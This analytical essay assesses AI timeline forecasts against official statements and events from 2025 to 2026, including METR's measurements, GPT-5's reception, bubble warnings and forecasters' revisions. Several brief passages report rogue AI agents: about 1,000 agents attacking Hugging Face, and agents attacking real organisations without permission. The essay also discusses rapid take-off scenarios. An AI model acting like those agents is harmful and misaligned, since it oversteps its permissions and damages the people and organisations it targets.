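*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later raised METR's estimate, putting GPT-5 at 214 minutes and o3 at 121. It used a larger set of tasks, with more than twice as many long ones. On those figures, the horizon was doubling about every four and a half months between the two releases. Officials who judged the launch in August 2025 can't be faulted for not knowing the revised figures, but the original estimate was available then and showed no slowdown.

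A sceptic could also cite METR's controlled trial of early-2025 tools, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that when an AI agent attempted some of the same tasks, its code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. These results are good evidence that the time horizon overstated how useful AI was at work. They don't show that progress had slowed, because earlier models could have had the same gap between tests and real work.

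### Why a model on the trend disappointed people

Part of the trouble was technical. GPT-5 was a set of models in which a fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model handled the hard ones, and a program called a router chose between them. The router broke for part of a day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios added that the fast model was a much smaller advance than the reasoning one, so many users were judging the system by its weaker model.

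The name GPT-5 also misled people. Each whole-number GPT had used roughly 100 times more computing power for training than the one before, so the public expected GPT-5 to be enormous. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it was probably trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had long used about 100 times more computing power than post-training, in which developers refine its behaviour and reasoning. New methods made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million.

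GPT-5 was a poor test of Marcus's claim about pure scaling, since OpenAI had not scaled up its training. A sceptic can reply that this choice is also evidence, because OpenAI would presumably have made the model bigger if that had still been the best use of its money. Epoch AI accepted that post-training offered better returns at the time, but expected OpenAI to go back to larger training runs once it had worked out how to combine them with post-training.

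People's impressions of GPT-5 also depended on which model they had used before. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, while GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. The horizon therefore doubled slightly faster between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (every 6.2 months) than between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (every 6.6 months). But hardly anyone went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because OpenAI had released several models in between. Someone who had been using o3 in July got an improvement of only about 47%.

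### How the White House read the launch

Two days after GPT-5's release, David Sacks, the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted the post. He said that Doomers, people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.

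Sacks thought the evidence showed the opposite. The leading models had similar scores and were developing different strengths. Companies kept overtaking one another, which he said should be impossible after a rapid take-off. He called the situation "Goldilocks" because five American companies were competing hard and none held all the power. He added that open models offered 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost. He acknowledged that all this could change, but called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

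His argument is strong against the idea that a single laboratory will pull away early and never be caught, but much weaker against near-term AGI. Most forecasters with early dates expected AI to speed up its own development only after it could do most of a researcher's work, and even the *AI 2027* scenario put that in 2027. Before that point, one would expect companies to have similar models, as they did in August 2025. The gap between companies is also weak evidence of how far any of them is from AGI, since five companies could reach it within months of each other.

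Sacks also left out a drawback of competition. Epoch AI thinks pressure from rivals was a major reason OpenAI released a smaller model instead of taking longer on a bigger one. The same pressure could lead a company to cut its safety tests short.

Sacks also wrote that "Oppenheimer has left the building", meaning that AI no longer called for comparisons with the atomic bomb. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it was treating GPT-5's reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had switched on extra safeguards as a precaution. Its partners in 5,000 hours of adversarial testing included Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The US government had therefore helped test the model for dangerous abilities, but Sacks's post did not mention the findings.

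Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, went further than Sacks, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". He did not define "imminent". GPT-5 was fairly good evidence against AGI arriving within six months, but one model could not have ruled it out within five years. Even Marcus thought AGI might be only eight to 15 years away.

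Social media posts are weak evidence of American policy, but these two contrast with von der Leyen's speech. She had predicted human-level reasoning for 2026 when technology executives were promising AGI, and the two Americans dismissed the prospect as executives were losing enthusiasm for the term. That summer Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

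Goldman also quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Tegmark suspected that Altman had changed his language to avoid regulation. Whatever the motive, companies had changed how they talked, while METR's trend had stayed the same. A government that followed what the companies said would have updated twice in four months, in opposite directions, without good reason for either. But executives at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still described themselves as "AGI-pilled", and Sacks came from the technology industry, so he may have been expressing a view he already held.

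### How far one release should have moved anyone

A likelihood ratio measures how much GPT-5 should have changed an official's beliefs about AGI. The table uses invented probabilities to illustrate this for two claims they might have held before the launch, one that AGI would arrive within a year and the other that it would arrive by the end of 2029.

| | AGI within a year | AGI by the end of 2029 |
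|---|---|---|
| Probability before the launch | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of a release like GPT-5 if the claim is true | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of a release like GPT-5 if the claim is false | 80% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the launch | 1.3% | 17% |

GPT-5's launch is strong evidence against AGI within a year, because a system that close to human ability should probably have looked more impressive. It is only weak evidence against AGI by 2029, since one likely route to AGI by then is a steady continuation of the existing trend, and GPT-5 was about as capable as that trend implied.

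If "effectively proven wrong" means a probability of 1%, an official who began with a 20% chance of AGI by 2029 would need evidence about 25 times as likely if the claim were false as if it were true. GPT-5's broken router and disappointing name are much weaker evidence than that.

People with the most aggressive forecasts did have reason to revise them. The *AI 2027* scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by about the time GPT-5 scored 74.9%, and its forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025. Anyone who had taken Altman's remarks about 2025 literally should also have become more doubtful of his next prediction. GPT-5 was therefore evidence against von der Leyen's claim about 2026. Neither the Commission nor the White House published a probability, so it is impossible to say how much either changed its view.

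Transformer warned that policymakers might conclude that AI was slowing down and that preparing for it was less urgent, and gave Sacks as an example. Britain made a more useful change that month when Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of AISI, became the prime minister's AI adviser. She kept her job at the institute, so the prime minister would get advice from someone whose staff tested the models.

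### The warnings of a bubble

A bubble is a rise in prices beyond what an asset's future earnings can justify. By the autumn of 2025, people in the industry were using the word themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that technology shares fell in August after Altman used it in answer to a reporter. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, spoke of an "industrial bubble" but insisted that the investment would be worthwhile.

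Officials were more measured. The Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system wrote in *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* that share valuations "appear stretched", particularly for technology companies focused on AI. The five largest companies made up almost 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, which was more than at any time in the previous 50 years. American shares were about as expensive relative to past profits as at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000, but cheaper than they had been then relative to expected profits.

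The committee concluded that markets would be exposed "should expectations around the impact of AI become less optimistic". Possible causes included slow AI progress, weak adoption, more competition and shortages of power or data. The committee also said that prices could rise further.

Later that month, in his foreword to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*, the fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, also saw "some parallels" with the late 1990s. He warned that high profit expectations might go unmet, "as often happens when new general-purpose technologies are introduced". In the same foreword, the IMF (2025) estimated that AI could soon add 0.4% to world output through higher productivity.

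Gourinchas thought a crash probably would not cause a wider financial crisis. AI-related investment had grown by less than 0.4% of American output since 2022, compared with 1.2% between 1995 and 2000, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*. But shareholders had more to lose than in 2001. In *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026), the IMF noted that American shares were worth 226% of annual output, up from 132% in 2001. A 20% fall in prices would wipe out wealth equal to about 45% of annual output, compared with 26% in 2001.

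The Bank of England's concern grew as companies borrowed more. Its December *Financial Stability Report* (2025) called many valuations "materially stretched". It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. If the shares crashed, lenders as well as shareholders would lose money.

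None of these institutions gave a date or a probability for a crash, so nobody can score the warnings as forecasts. Each warning still explained what could go wrong and why, which made it better than most official statements about AGI. The institutions also didn't predict that AI would stop improving. In *All chips in!* (2025), Bank of England staff wrote that if AI became as transformative as some of its developers expected, share prices might prove too low.

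### Why share prices can fall while AI improves

Investors often value a company by multiplying its expected annual profit by a number called the price-to-earnings ratio. The Bank's staff put the typical ratio for AI shares in October 2025 at 31, compared with 19 for the S&P 500 as a whole. The higher ratio may be reasonable, because investors pay more when they expect profits to grow. If a company's profits rise by 25% a year and its share price stays the same, its ratio falls from 31 to 19 in a little over two years.

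A hypothetical AI company has annual revenue of $100 billion. It releases a better model and its revenue rises by a fifth, but rivals release equally good models and it has to cut its prices. Later, interest rates rise and investors become less willing to pay for distant profits.

| | At first | After the better model and the price cuts | After interest rates rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
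| Profit margin | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Profit | $30 billion | $24 billion | $24 billion |
| Price-to-earnings ratio | 31 | 31 | 19 |
| Value of the company | $930 billion | $744 billion | $456 billion |

The company has lost about half its value, although its technology has improved and more people are paying for it. If it had also borrowed heavily to build data centres, its shareholders would lose even more, because it would have to repay the same debts from a smaller profit.

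This makes Sacks's good news look worse to an investor. If five companies sell similar models, and open ones provide most of the capability for a fraction of the price, none of the five can charge much. For this reason, the Bank listed increased competition among the things that could bring share prices down.

Progress in AI can itself cause share prices to fall. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model, and shares dropped in many companies that supply the AI industry with chips and power. Investors feared that developers might need less computing power than expected.

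### The fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026, a year after the Bank of England's first warning. Anyone who had read that warning as a forecast of an immediate crash would have been wrong, but the danger had increased in the meantime. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank noted a substantial rise in borrowing to invest in shares.

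Share prices fell sharply on 5 November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported during trading that the 100 largest companies on the Nasdaq were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Nvidia was down 9% and its rival AMD was down 15%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow to build data centres and rent them out, had lost at least half their value since the October record.

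Investors had several reasons to sell, and weak AI models were not a prominent one. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and voters had backed measures against new data centres. Interest rates had risen since the summer, which made borrowing harder for smaller firms. Some investors also doubted that the enormous spending would ever pay off. One fund manager told Reuters that the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI", but added that AI would still transform the world in the long run.

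An earlier drop that autumn is even harder to blame on disappointing technology. Shares fell on 14 September after AI executives called for the industry to slow down, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

The next fall in share prices, on 4 December, gives sceptics stronger evidence. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's target, after a muted response to GPT-6.2. Flat revenue is evidence of weak demand, and a better guide than a share price to whether customers find a new model useful. But the target was ambitious, and OpenAI had still grown very quickly. Its $50 billion was well above the $30.4 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had earned between them, on the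 same annualised basis, at the end of 2025.

As with GPT-5, the commercial response was a poor guide to the model's abilities. Three days before that drop, AISI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's hardest simulated network without human help. An official who judged AI by the stock market that week would have wrongly concluded that the technology was faltering.

Share prices can still affect how fast AI improves later, because companies need money to build data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, now expected spending growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expected the largest companies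 to spend more than $1 trillion that year. If he is right, forecasts that assume computing power will keep growing at its recent rate should hold for another year or so, but may be too optimistic after that.

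## 2026: faster progress and another shift in official tone

In 2026 AI improved faster than almost all forecasters had expected, most obviously in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054.

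In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict this. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt had an interest in the outcome, having spent his career in the technology industry, but he was right and Marcus, a prominent sceptic, was wrong. This is only one case, and Schmidt's forecast that AGI would arrive within three to five years is still open.

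Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with what happened. He made the first two in the table himself in August 2025, and both were higher than most people's at the time.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems) | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming problems) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
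| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the industry's hype. He therefore had a reason to look for forecasts that were too low, but he also published his own failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. His "almost everyone" is a slight exaggeration, because the 421 people who forecast AI's progress in 2025 were nearly right about FrontierMath. Forecasters were also mostly right that AI would not yet have a large effect on output or employment.

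Company leaders were the main group that had been too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He suggests anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Von der Leyen's "next year" meant the end of 2026 at the latest, 19 months after her speech. Allowing up to three times as long would extend that to early 2030. Todd's rule comes from forecasts of narrower things than AGI, so it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, but it suggests that the Commission could have used the executives' statements if it had discounted them first.

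### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, forecasts based on past trends will underestimate progress. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

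METR's main measurement used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. On this index, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR's overall estimate was "around twice", but it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

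METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the true overall figure were 1.4, AI alone would account for only about 1.3.

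In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported a much larger change among its own engineers, who were each producing about eight times as many lines of code per day as before. The company added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The two figures are compatible because writing code is only part of research. For example, if a 100-hour project is split evenly between writing code and waiting for experiments to run, making the coding eight times faster cuts the total to about 56 hours, so the project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

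METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Partway through the project, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for future access. One member of its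 team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The tests are another weakness, because they consist of well-specified tasks and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on many of them. The estimate is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, weaker evidence that the pace has doubled, and not much evidence about other companies. Public data support a more modest claim about the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed the acceleration to models that reason at length before answering.

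In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Forecasters changed their minds twice

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, spent much of 2025 pushing its dates back, but then brought them forward by a year or more because of METR's estimate.

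Others also moved their timelines later. After GPT-5's release, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved its estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years.

By November 2025 the AI Futures Project's later dates had become political news. Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. His complaint was only partly fair. The group had chosen the title *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), but its median dates had always been later than 2027, as it pointed out in a note added to the scenario that month.

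AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

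In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it also acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from METR's time horizons, since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder. It began using two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers.

Five days after METR published its report, the group made its largest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They used the term for AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a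 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

| Date of forecast | Change | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in the old model | Smaller expected speed-up from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New results in early 2026 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Engineers' speed-up and company revenue |
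| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December 2025 and November 2026 changes both depended on how much AI speeds up research. The group had lowered its estimate of that speed-up, but METR's report suggested that it was already large. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026.

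Lifland and colleagues mostly took the surprising measurement as a sign that the model was wrong, though the measurement itself may be wrong. Simpler methods that extended recent trends gave some support to their view, producing dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But METR's range for the overall acceleration, from 1.3 to 3, implies a speed-up from AI of between about 1.2 and 2.6, and the lower end would give much less reason to move the date. Lifland's group published its update quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

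Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had changed its forecast for the arrival of superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. This is useful confirmation only to the extent that Sentinel had reasons other than METR's report.

These reversals limit how far anyone can use forecasters to judge officials. A minister who predicted an automated coder by 2028 would have looked rash compared with the AI Futures Project's forecast in December 2025 and unremarkable compared with its forecast the following April. A critic therefore has to compare an official's prediction with forecasts from the same month, preferably from several groups with different methods. If full-time specialists can change their forecasts by years within twelve months, no official should give a single year without a wide range around it.

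The forecasters published their reasons each time their estimates swung, so readers could see which assumption had changed. The swings therefore don't mean that the forecasters were careless. Governments have rarely explained their changes this way. When von der Leyen said that expectations had moved from 2050 to 2026, she didn't give the evidence behind the change.

### Scoring the claims of 2025

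Less than four weeks of 2026 remain, which is late enough to judge von der Leyen's claim that AI would "approach human reasoning" this year. Whether she was right depends almost entirely on what that phrase means.

She was right if approaching human reasoning means rivaling skilled people on difficult reasoning problems, since AI proved theorems in 2026 that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Her critics took her to mean that AI would match a person across nearly all cognitive tasks, and by that stricter standard she was wrong. METR found that AI still could not do the most important parts of model training alone, even at a company with strong reasons to use it for them. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts are among the most aggressive, still expected AI that could do all white-collar work to come later.

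Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of her sources, has a definition that falls between these. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, his "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, build difficult software from scratch, and use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. AI can clearly do the first of these, but being excellent at mathematics doesn't show that it can do the others.

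The table shows the claim's Brier score, assuming that "we expect" meant 65%, the middle of "likely" on the British yardstick. It also shows the score of an imaginary critic who said 10%.

| | Loose reading (happened) | Strict reading (has not happened) |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, read as 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Critic at 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The loose reading has some support. Von der Leyen said that officials had once expected the same thing around 2050, which fits the date Metaculus forecasters gave in early 2020 for weakly general AI better than the 2060 date researchers gave for human-level machines. She also said "approach", which is weaker than "match". Still, a listener could reasonably have understood her to mean AGI, and when scientists objected, the Commission did not say that she had meant something narrower.

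Three executives would not be a good source even if they turned out to be right. But the scientists' statement that no data supported imminent human-level reasoning looks weaker after the mathematical results of 2026.

Krishnan's claim in August 2025 that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong" also depends on what the terms mean. If "imminent" meant by the end of 2026 and AGI meant AI that matches people at nearly everything, AGI was not imminent. If "imminent" meant before 2029, the question is still open, though the evidence since his post mostly counts against his claim. On the loosest definition of AGI, which requires only difficult reasoning, AI qualified 13 months after his post.

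Even where Krishnan was right about the outcome, "proven" was too strong. If we treat it as a 1% forecast that AGI would arrive within his period, he scores 0.0001 if it does not arrive, which is almost perfect, and 0.98 if it does, which is almost the worst possible. A 10% forecast would have scored 0.01 and 0.81. The more extreme claim barely improves his score if he is right, and it gave officials less reason to prepare in case he was wrong.

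His colleague David Sacks had dismissed the idea of a rapid take-off in which AI improves itself. METR's report is evidence for the first stage of that process, because AI is helping people build better AI, but not for the later stages, in which one laboratory leaves the others behind and people no longer do the work. Sacks had acknowledged that the situation could change, which makes his statement easier to defend than Krishnan's.

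Marcus made the most testable claim, writing in November 2025 that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, "and never was". The term ends in January 2029, so he may yet be right about the date. He also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade, but a year later Kokotajlo clearly disagreed.

### What American officials said in autumn 2026

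In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called on the industry to slow work on its most advanced models. The US president contradicted them, although critics who accused governments of hype had assumed that officials would repeat whatever the executives told them.

On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX", and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that in another post he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fears to warnings about climate change. He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

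Trump's posts are about danger, not when AGI will arrive. Someone could expect AGI in 2027 and still think that people would stay in control of it. The posts therefore can't show that his timeline was too long, but they do show that he was confident despite poor evidence. He gave no probability and cited no test results, although the British government's institute had recently seen AI agents attack real organisations without permission.

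Two weeks later Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, and he published his opening statement in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He told the senators there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Six weeks later he and his colleagues moved their date to 2027, so the forecast he had given the senators was out of date by mid-November. But because he had given a date and a probability, the senators could tell exactly what had changed.

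Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose much more. His main example was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by about 1,000 AI agents. He said there had been several such groups of rogue agents, and that METR had been able to investigate only one incident, with six days on OpenAI's premises. He also proposed limiting the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, which he put at about half for OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggested 10% as an example of a limit.

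Kokotajlo offered a way to tell whether the executives who had asked for a slowdown meant it or, as critics might suspect, wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. If they were sincere, he argued, progress towards automated research at their own companies would visibly slow. This is a good test of regulatory capture because it relies on conduct instead of motives, but only someone with access to the companies' internal data could apply it. Five weeks later, METR reported that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

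Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also responded to the executives' warnings. In an interview published on 3 October, he complained of "alarmism without solutions" and said that the people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility for the risks. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

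Bessent had a point, since nothing prevents a company from slowing its own work. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't, and the overall pace will hardly change. Bessent used the same reasoning when he said the United States could not lose its lead to China. If a country can't safely slow down unless its rival does, an executive can reasonably say the same about a company.

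He also warned that Chinese models could be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones but lacked guardrails. In August 2025, Sacks had used almost the same figure for open models, but as evidence of healthy competition.

Bessent announced that the United States would propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. In September, he had talked with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, about rogue AI agents and about terrorists and other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. That conversation suggests the US government did not regard these risks as a hoax.

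Trump's language then softened. On 4 October, less than three weeks after the "hoax" posts, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

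The two November remarks are compatible if Trump wanted light or voluntary guardrails, but they are too vague to show which guardrails he would accept. How seriously he spoke of the danger had changed since September, while his opposition to binding rules had stayed much the same.

### Staff, money and rules

The government's actions are better evidence than Trump's choice of words. The task force is the clearest new commitment, since somebody has to staff it. Placing it under the head of national intelligence suggests that the White House sees superintelligence as a security matter, and intelligence agencies are used to collecting information that others want to hide. But a task force can produce a report and disband, so its announcement is weak evidence of how much the government is prepared to do.

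The warning system for AI incidents was still a proposal when Bessent described it, and Trump had said the week before that he did not want an AI safety deal with China. Such a system would be cheap enough to justify even to someone who thought a catastrophe very unlikely, and it would also help with ordinary accidents and criminal attacks.

The administration had given the companies no regulatory reason to slow down, so any restraint depended on their own sense of responsibility. Bessent's position left that choice to the same executives whose commercial incentives critics had warned about for years. Scepticism about what those executives say is a reason to inspect their companies, and it is hard to see how it could justify leaving the risks to them.

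Elsewhere, governments' commitments did not closely match their language. The European Commission's president had made the boldest forecast, but the Commission responded to the AI incidents of 2026 with its team of 38 officials. Although British ministers had mostly spoken in vague terms since 2025, Britain had an institute whose own tests allowed it to be the first to report GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking abilities.

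But no government produced the year's most influential evidence about AI research. In 2016 the White House had recommended that officials track progress towards AGI and that companies tell them when a milestone was near. Ten years later, the nonprofit METR did that work at Anthropic, and the company decided how long METR could work there and what the public could read. Any of the three governments could easily have paid for two and a half people for eleven weeks, which is about half a year of one person's time. METR also needed a legal right to enter, finish every check it had planned and publish what it found, which only a government could have given it.
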